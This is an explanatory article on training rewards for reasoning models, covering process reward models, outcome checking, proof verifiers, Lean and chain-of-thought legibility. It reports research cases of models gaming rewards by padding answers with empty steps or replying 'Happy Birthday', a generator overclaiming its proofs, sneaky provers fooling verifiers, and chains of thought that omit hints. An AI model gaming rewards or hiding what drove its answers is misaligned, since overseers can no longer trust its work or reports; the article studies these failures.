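Answer checking has remained the main reward for reasoning in later open models. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, released in December 2025, describes rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, along with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, a language model scores each response against criteria written for that prompt. Moonshot had described a similar division for Kimi K2 in July 2025, using checkable rewards where it could and having the model itself judge responses against written criteria elsewhere.

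The one partial exception is a special version of V3.2, for which DeepSeek added the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2. That method scores the arguments in written proofs.

In their August 2026 survey of the field, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues treat known answers and test suites as the foundation of training for reasoning. They describe learned judges and lists of criteria as ways to extend it to tasks such as creative writing. They warn that these judges' scores are only substitutes for the real objective and become less reliable as they depend less on independent evidence.

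Yang and colleagues also explain why the question of step rewards may come up again. In most training on mathematics, the model writes one response and receives one reward. An agent that operates a computer takes many actions with only partial information, and an early mistake may not become apparent until much later, so credit assignment becomes a central difficulty.

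## Why are process rewards hard to use in reinforcement learning?

A PRM can be good at choosing among finished solutions and still be a poor source of rewards. Gan and colleagues tested both uses with an ordinary PRM trained on part of PRM800K. Using it to choose among samples from six models raised average accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.4% to 69.1%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning with its rewards averaged 59.0% on six mathematics tests, slightly below its 59.2% before training. Rewarding final answers alone raised the average to 63.0%.

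A fixed set of solutions contains text that the PRM overrates only by chance, whereas reinforcement learning keeps making such text more common.

### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues watched this happen. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with the reward

5 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n,

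where r_k is a PRM's score for step k. The PRM had learned from automatic labels made with Math-Shepherd's method. One problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97, although they contained no mathematics. It then went on adding steps, some only a word long and one just an emoji. The step scores were lower by then, but still above zero, and the total reward came to 146.42. A right answer was worth only 5.

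Three made-up solutions show why adding up step scores has this effect:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Sum plus answer reward | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, five steps | five at 0.90 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| B: the same, plus ten trivial steps | five at 0.90, ten at 0.98 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 0.90 |
| C: wrong answer, one bad step, ten trivial steps | four at 0.90, one at 0.10, ten at 0.98 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.10 |

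If the reward is the sum of the scores, padding doubles the reward for a right answer, and the padded wrong answer beats the concise right one. Increasing the reward for right answers wouldn't fix this, because C could still win with more padding. Averaging the scores doesn't fix it either, since A and C both average 0.90. Taking the minimum fixes it because adding a step can't raise the minimum, though it can lower it.

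Gao and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a trivial step earns nothing and a step that scores 0.1 loses 0.8. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and drops the last step's score. In the total, all the scores cancel except the first step's, so a longer solution earns no more than a short one.

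The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always writes its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and ORM | 30.6% |
| Final answer and PRM | 11.2% |
| Final answer and PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer and PRM with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training data, and the model got even worse after that. When Gao and colleagues also tried normalising the step scores, as DeepSeekMath had done, accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass but 12.4% after the fifth, so this kind of reward hacking may not show up in a short training run. The ORM made no difference, presumably because it only estimates what the answer key already shows exactly.

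With both remedies, the PRM improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding final answers alone. But across six Qwen models and several measures of accuracy, Gao and colleagues found only one case in which the repaired PRM didn't help.

### Taking the lowest score

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to adding up the rewards. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among solutions often rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the total of all rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the total with the minimum, so every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, and later steps get no credit.

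Suppose a PRM that can give negative scores rates four steps at 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit with the sum | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Credit with the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit because a good step follows it. (In practice, training also compares these figures with those of other solutions.)

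Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they used the sum of the step rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The PRM gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty attempts at solving it, so the model learned to discuss approaches without trying to solve the problem.

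With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The model reached 49.3% without an answer key, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers alone. But at about training step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening line can't reflect that no solution follows. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with no real steps has no weak step to lower its score.

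The researchers saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. They prevented it by also rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that improvement came from one 40-question competition test, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three versions' averages were within a percentage point of one another. For the other two Qwen models, combining the rewards beat rewarding final answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and the gains were spread more evenly across the tests.

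### Step boundaries, corrections, drift and cost

DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs was that general reasoning has no obvious unit to call a step. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the policy controls where its steps end. In Gao's experiment, the policy split its text into one-word steps and so received more scores. In one of Cheng's experiments, the formula for comparing solutions penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single step. Marking steps with line breaks is harmless when people label finished text, but the policy can exploit it once each break affects the reward.

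Taking the minimum has the same flaw as multiplying the scores, since one low score gives the whole solution a low score even if the model later corrects the mistake. To test how much corrections matter, Gan and colleagues removed the repair probability from their PRM. Accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 65.4% to 63.2%, which removed nearly all of the PRM's advantage over final-answer rewards. This is only one experiment, but reasoning models backtrack often, so the effect could well be larger for models with longer chains of thought.

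The policy also drifts away from the solutions the PRM was trained on. In one run that rewarded both steps and answers, Cheng and colleagues saw the model begin to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker accepted them. The PRM didn't mark them down either, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such text in its training data. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers' repetition detector missed.

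Retraining the PRM on the policy's latest solutions would reduce the drift. PRIME does this with little extra computation because it needs only outcome labels, but retraining with step labels is much harder. Gao's team used batches of 32,768 solutions for its 7-billion-parameter models. If each solution had ten steps and Math-Shepherd's method sampled eight completions from each step, relabelling one batch would take about 2.6 million completions.

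Even a PRM that stays fixed during training adds computation, because it is a second network, as large as the policy in Gao's experiments, and has to process every solution. But processing a solution is much faster than generating one, so step rewards could make up for the added computation if they shortened training enough.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Padding is an old problem in reinforcement learning, and it has a precise solution. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* which extra rewards can guide a system without changing which behaviour is best. They start with a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number. In reasoning, a state is the problem plus the solution so far, and Φ might estimate the chance of success. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

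F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, each step simply earns the change in potential.

Suppose a problem starts with a potential of 0.4:

| Event | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Trivial step | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mistake | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Correction and further progress | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| End of the solution | 0 | −0.9 |

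The rewards add up to −0.4, as they would for any other solution to this problem, because the potentials between the start and the end cancel out. Padding earns nothing, and a model that makes a mistake can earn back what it lost. Only the final answer determines which solution gets the higher total. The extra rewards can still speed up learning, because they arrive at the steps that changed the potential.

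*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the result holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as long as the potential at the end of each attempt is zero. If developers used the PRM's last score as the final potential instead, a solution could again earn more by ending in text that the PRM overrates. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

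Ordinary PRM scores don't have this form. Delta comes close, but its total includes the first step's score, which gives the policy a small incentive to make that step score well. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards are changes in the chance of success, so they fit the formula much better.

In practice the guarantee is easy to lose. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model supply the potential and warns that the guarantee fails if more than about 1% of the model's scores are malformed or out of range. Partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of solutions, *TACO* (2026), which uses potentials to train agents with tools, treats the theorem as support for its design and not as a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses it only as a model of what a good step reward should look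 like. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a limited training run may never reach.

The guarantee also conflicts with the original purpose of process supervision. Suppose two solutions reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and the other with an error in its reasoning. With potential-based rewards, both earn the same total reward, so the model has no lasting incentive to prefer the sound one. A developer who wants the model to favour legible or valid reasoning for its own sake has to use rewards that change which policy is best, and then the PRM's mistakes can change it too.

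### What final results reveal about steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, final results contain nearly all the information a perfect step judge would provide. Under those conditions, even a perfect judge would be of limited use.

Their argument can be illustrated with a robot that takes corridor A or B to the same room and then leaves by door X or Y. An observer sees only the total reward for each route:

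| | Door X | Door Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 8 |
| Corridor B | 7 | 5 |

Corridor A is worth 3 more than corridor B whichever door follows, and door X is worth 2 more than door Y. The route totals are therefore enough to compare individual steps. This works because both corridors lead to the same room, and a door's value doesn't depend on which corridor was taken.

Jia and colleagues fit a step-reward function r̂ whose sums match the observed totals, then use it to predict how well a new policy π will do. With high probability, the error satisfies

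|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^{3/2} √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

J(π) is the policy's true expected reward and J_r̂(π) is the predicted value. H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. If the new policy takes an action in 5% of its attempts and that action appears in only 0.1% of the recorded attempts, C is at least 50. The sign ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

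Step labels can't remove the need for coverage, so the researchers concluded that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. They suggested that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The theorem requires that:

- the data already exist, and the system doesn't explore while it learns
- the data cover what the new policy will do
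- the true step rewards are among the candidates and add up to the observed total

The remaining factors can be large. To keep the bound on the error constant, the number of attempts, n, has to grow in proportion to H³, where H is the number of steps. Ten times as many steps could therefore require a thousand times as many attempts, though this is an upper limit and fewer may be enough.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot example doesn't fit language models well. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model works token by token, covering states and actions essentially means covering whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 50 choices, C is 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, and the bound is useless. Networks generalise between similar texts,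 which may be why outcome training works so well anyway, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

They also proved results that apply more directly to PRMs. Rewarding each step by its advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected result, leads to the same best policy as the true reward, whichever policy is used to measure the advantage. Rewarding the expected result itself, which is what Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of the maximum reward. The padding example gives some intuition for this, since ten idle steps at a 90% chance of success receive ten scores of 0.9 but no advantage.

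### The case for step rewards on long tasks

Most training explores as it learns, and the theory for that setting is less favourable to outcome supervision. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions. The paper also describes a two-step task whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed to learn this task grows roughly with d² with step rewards, but exponentially with d with outcomes alone. This shows that step rewards can be indispensable, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't show how often they are.

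Successes also become rare on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task. With 20 actions it succeeds 36% of the time, and almost every group of 16 attempts contains a success. With 100 actions it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and about 91% of groups contain no success. GRPO gets no training signal from those groups if only the outcome is rewarded, but a step reward can still distinguish an attempt that failed at action 90 from one that failed at action 3.

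Gan and colleagues used their PRM during training only in this situation. Accuracy on AIME, their hardest test, was 23.3% after training on final answers alone, 38.9% with their PRM, and 16.7% with an ordinary PRM. Step rewards can therefore help most where outcomes give no signal, but a bad PRM can also do the most damage there, because no right answer is available to counteract it.

There is also good evidence that step rewards can make training faster. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, runs that used the PRM with the minimum needed about 30% as many training steps as runs trained on final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. PRIME reported a similar speedup. Both results come from small Qwen models answering mathematics problems in a single response. These experiments don't test whether the speedup grows with the length of the task, as the argument about rare successes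 implies.

Work on longer tasks in 2026 has focused on rewards that models can't exploit by padding their work with unnecessary steps. *SHAPE* (2026) trains models on long reasoning with a potential and a discount that depends on length. If the potential stays at 0.8 and the discount is 0.95, a step that makes no progress receives a reward of 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.04, so padding slightly lowers the total reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can teach an agent to put off finishing. Rewarding each milestone only once keeps these bonuses from accumulating, although it can still change which course of action looks best.

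For agents that use tools, *TACO* measures the potential by asking for an answer partway through the task. A web search gets a reward of +1 if the agent would have answered wrongly before it and answers correctly after it. The reward is 0 if the agent already had the right answer and keeps it, and −1 if the search results lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This distinguishes a useful search from one that merely came before a success, which a single reward at the end can't do within one attempt. But each trial answer must be checked against a known correct answer, so the method works only on tasks whose outcomes a program could already reward.

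## Where are steps and proofs judged in training today?

Checking final answers works only when a task has a short answer to match. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it instantly. A proof ends with the statement to be proved even if the argument is wrong, so a developer training a model to write proofs needs something that can judge the argument itself.

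People can't grade proofs on the scale that reinforcement learning requires. The mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad proofs in June 2025, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. *Proof-RM* (2026), which presents a reward model for proofs, cites an estimate that labelling a single olympiad-level question takes experts hours and costs hundreds of dollars. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training. At $100 each, grading that many proofs by hand would cost $530 million.

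One way round this is to use a known proof without grading anything. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, proposed a method that favours chains of thought after which the model finds a known proof more probable. With x as the problem, c as a chain of thought and a* as the known proof, they rely on Jensen's inequality:

log E_c[π(a* | x, c)] ≥ E_c[log π(a* | x, c)].

The developer wants to raise the left side, the model's overall chance of producing the known proof. The right side is a lower bound on the left and is easier to estimate from samples, so raising it raises the minimum value the left can take. But the method needs a written proof for every problem, and it gives little credit to a valid argument that differs from the known proof.

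### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs. They had found that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and also accepted invalid proofs as correct, even ones with obvious flaws.

They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique that lists any faults, and then gives its own grade, s′. If the mathematician's grade was s, the verifier's reward is

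1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the critique follows the required format.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the faults listed in the critique are real, so a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade because of a fault it had made up and still earn the full reward. Mathematicians therefore graded a set of critiques as well, and the researchers used these grades to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the faults in a critique are real and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On proofs held back from training, the average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise its scores, so they may overstate the improvement.

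The last part is the generator, which writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for honest assessment too:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade that the generator gives itself, and m is a score for the quality of its self-critique. With m = 1, the rewards look like this:

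| Proof | Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting a fatal flaw but none for hiding it. It gets the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes. But the formula doesn't reward it for expressing the right amount of doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of deserving a score of 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. Claiming 1 earns an average of 60% of the honesty reward, claiming 0.5 earns 50%, and claiming 0 earns 40%, so the generator does best by claiming 1.

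As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many critiques of the same proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade survive the vote, the proof gets that grade.
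4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they gave no figure. Repeated checking helps with subtle faults, though not with those the verifier never detects. If one critique has a 10% chance of catching a certain fault, 64 independent critiques have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once.

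For hard competition problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It kept the best proofs and rewrote them in response to the critiques, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were up. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem.

| Competition | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
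| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, and the last with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two scores are good enough for a gold medal. On the Putnam, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. These results are strong evidence that the proofs were sound, because people graded them. The generator also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this evidence is weaker because the grades came from the same verifier that had supplied the generator's training reward. Shao and colleagues didn't report how well the generator would have done without the honesty reward or the meta-verifier, so the contribution of each is unknown.

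### Whole-proof grades and step scores

Like OpenAI's 2023 PRM, DeepSeek's verifier learned from human judgements of reasoning and can rank solutions without an answer key. It also writes critiques, as some later PRMs do. But it gives the whole proof one grade, which avoids several problems that PRMs have in reinforcement learning. Nobody has to define a step, the generator can't get more reward by adding trivial steps, and a mistake it corrects before writing the final proof doesn't lower its reward.

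The disadvantage is coarser credit assignment. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on a single reward for each response, so a fault in the ninth line of a proof also counts against the eight sound lines before it. The critique includes the fault's location, but the generator uses this only to revise the proof, and it isn't used in the training update.

DeepSeek also used its verifier to train the generator, whereas Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose among finished solutions. This brings DeepSeekMath-V2 closer to what OpenAI had hoped for in 2023. It still falls short because the verifier reads only the final proof, not the chain of thought before it. Grading the proof resembles process supervision because the proof is itself reasoning, but for the much longer chain of thought that produced it, the grade is an outcome reward.

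### OpenAI's olympiad model and the "universal verifier"

In July 2025, four months before DeepSeek's paper, an experimental OpenAI model also solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 out of 42. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcements by two of the model's developers, Alex Wei and Noam Brown. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, and three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on the score. Brown wrote that the team had developed new techniques for "hard-to-verify tasks", and noted that experts take hours to grade olympiad proofs.

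In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that earlier reinforcement learning had mostly concentrated on verifiable rewards, and that the team became excited when it saw progress on tasks without them. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the things that had contributed a lot to the result.

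So OpenAI had some way of grading proofs, and its researchers considered it important. They didn't say whether the grader was a language model, whether it compared proofs with reference solutions, or whether it scored individual steps. The model also gave "no answer" to the sixth problem instead of inventing a proof. DeepSeek's honesty reward encourages the same behaviour, but OpenAI hasn't explained how its model learned it.

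Before GPT-5 came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* described a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even in creative writing. According to the article, which drew on reporting by the technology publication The Information, OpenAI had also used the verifier for the olympiad model. This fits Hsu's remark and would make the method similar to DeepSeek's verifier, but the account comes from journalists, not OpenAI. On how it trains its reasoning models, OpenAI said in its GPT-5 system card only that it uses reinforcement learning to teach them to think before they answer. Hsu told Scientific American that GPT-5 didn't have the new capabilities from the olympiad project.

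### Proofs that a computer checks

OpenAI's team chose not to use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Brown said the team wanted general reasoning ability, and Wei added that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise. But where mathematicians can formalise a problem, Lean checks proofs far more reliably than any language model.

A user writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. Process and outcome supervision coincide here, because a model rewarded only for finished proofs that pass is rewarded only for proofs in which every step is valid, so trace errors can't occur. Lean also reports where a failed proof went wrong, so it can supply step labels without human readers.

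Lean checks whether a step follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the model arrived at it. In the algebra problem from the beginning, the model got x = 4 ÷ 2 from x² = 4 by halving. To justify that method in Lean, it would have to prove that x = a ÷ 2 whenever x is positive and x² = a, which is impossible because the rule fails for a = 9. But the line x = 4 ÷ 2 is itself true, so Lean would accept it with a proper justification.

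Google DeepMind used Lean as the source of reward for AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* explains that AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For the hardest competition problems, it also generated millions of variants and learned from them before answering. Translation errors matter less in this kind of training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise problem to practise on.

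They matter much more when a developer wants Lean to check a proof written in English. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a language model translate written solutions into the language of Coq, a similar proof checker, to find which ones contained errors. This gave the right verdict on only 2% to 7% of solutions, presumably because most translations failed. A language model that just read the solutions judged 88% to 91% of them correctly, but approving every solution would have done nearly as well, because 79% to 90% had reached the right answer. Zhou and Zhang's own method, which used a simpler formal language and checked each statement with algebra and logic software, judged 92% to 96% correctly.

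Models became much better at this within a year and a half. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution to a famous open problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and check it.

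Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compared this with an estimate from 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person about 40 hours. Cook assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long. The 166 pages of OpenAI's paper would then have needed

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours of elapsed time may include a lot of computing. Even so, formalising a proof of this length by hand would have taken a large team several years.

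Readers of the English paper that accompanies the Lean proof can't assume that Lean has checked each step in it. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that AI translations into Lean often fail to match the original text, and that OpenAI's formal proof doesn't match its written one. Hansen also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular one. Hansen's objection also doesn't affect the validity of the Lean proof itself.

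### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

Lean can't check an essay or a policy memo. For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics written for each prompt, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do in their general training. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points earned. A rubric for a memo on a new bus route might give two points for estimating the cost, one for answering the main objection and one for giving a source for every figure. A memo that misses only the objection would earn three of the four points.

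Rubrics can be cheaper than grading by hand because people write the criteria once and a model applies them to thousands of responses. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback can contain correlated errors. For example, a judge that accepts a made-up source in one memo may do so in every memo, and training will then make such sources more common.

A rubric can also list the reasoning a good answer needs, which brings back a form of process supervision. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tried this on 150 mathematics and logic puzzles. For each puzzle, people wrote a "skeleton" of two to ten assertions that a correct solution must establish. A Gemini model checked each step of a solution against the skeleton, and the scoring formula subtracted more for an early error than for a late one. Among 14 models, the best score for final answers was 5.8 out of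 10. When reasoning counted for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%, the best score fell to 5.14 and the average was 4.36.

Part of that drop may not reflect bad reasoning, because the formula also subtracts points when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference. A model could therefore lose points for being thorough. Zheng, Zhai and their colleagues used the scores to compare models, not to train them. If the scores were used as a training reward, this penalty would teach a model to write the expected number of steps. The Gemini judge was the best of several candidates, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with human scores, a large enough difference for a policy to exploit.

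### Step rewards for agents

An agent that uses tools acts on the world while it works, so a bad step can do harm even when the task ends well. Suppose an airline's agent has to move a passenger to a later flight. A program can check the final result by looking for a booking on the new flight and a cancellation on the old one. But an agent that cancels the old booking before confirming that the new flight has a free seat will still pass this check if a seat is available. This is the agent's version of a trace error, and a judge that evaluates each action could catch it.

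Some actions are easy for a program to check. Yang and colleagues list program execution and observable changes in the agent's environment among the sources of reward that don't need a person to judge each attempt. These checks can come partway through a task or at the end. *TACO*, for example, rewards a search that corrects the agent's trial answer. But a program can't check whether a search that found nothing was sensible, or whether a plan is promising. A language model has to judge those, as in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. That experiment used the judge only to choose actions while the agent worked, not to supply rewards in training.

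OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an April 2026 interview that long tasks have much in common with tasks that are hard to evaluate (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). A mathematics problem that takes a year has a clear test of success at the end, but deciding what to do on the first day is open-ended. He said part of the research challenge is to teach models "to evaluate partial progress", which was the original purpose of PRMs. Pachocki reported "very encouraging signs" that reinforcement learning could extend to more general domains, but he didn't describe the rewards that OpenAI uses there or give any results.

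## Did reasoning models turn out legible and trustworthy?

The open reasoning models were trained mainly on outcomes, and OpenAI's o1 probably was too. Ought had warned against this kind of training in 2022. It expected that training a whole system on one measure would soon make its parts impossible to interpret separately, and that capable systems would game the measure. In these models, the prediction about gaming has held up better than the one about interpretability.

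### Readable without step-by-step approval

The steps of o1's chain of thought turned out to be readable. OpenAI published several examples in its September 2024 announcement. In one, the task was to crack a code in which "oyfjdnisdr" meant "think". The model found that the coded word was twice as long as the plain one and tried averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters. The first pair, o and y, are the 15th and 25th letters, which average to 20, the position of t. A reader can check the other four pairs by hand in the same way.

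There is no public evidence that people approved o1's reasoning step by step. It was probably readable anyway because language models start by learning from human writing, and reinforcement learning then favours some of the ways they can already reason. In 2023 Lightman and others wrote that process supervision was "more likely to produce interpretable reasoning". That may still be true, but the example of o1 suggests that a model can reason readably without process supervision.

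OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and showed them a summary written by a model instead. A user who wants to check o1's argument has only that summary and the final answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner test, because DeepSeek disclosed its rewards and none of them depended on what the reasoning contained. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

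reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of a reward equal to the fraction of words in a chain of thought that are in the question's language. For a question in English, 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones score 0.9. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more and more during training without the reward. Adding the reward kept the model to one language, left its mathematics performance about the same and made its coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer reasoning they can read.

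Outcome training reduced legibility somewhat, as Ought would have expected, but a reward based on a simple word count restored part of it with a small loss in performance. The reward doesn't guarantee legibility, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained directly for solutions that are easy to check, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Three of the six authors had also worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used grade-school mathematics problems and a game between models:

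1. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger "helpful prover" earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky prover" earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions from both, and the cycle repeats.

When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. But the prover's own accuracy improved less than it would have with training on answers alone.

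This complicates OpenAI's 2023 claim of a negative alignment tax, which was based on choosing among finished solutions. When OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that people could check, the tax was positive. Training the sneaky prover to convince a small verifier also made its false arguments more convincing to people, who became worse at judging its solutions.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

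A chain of thought can be easy to read and still leave out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to A when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

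Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and R1 in 39%. The rates were lower, 20% and 29%, for hints that raised safety concerns, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

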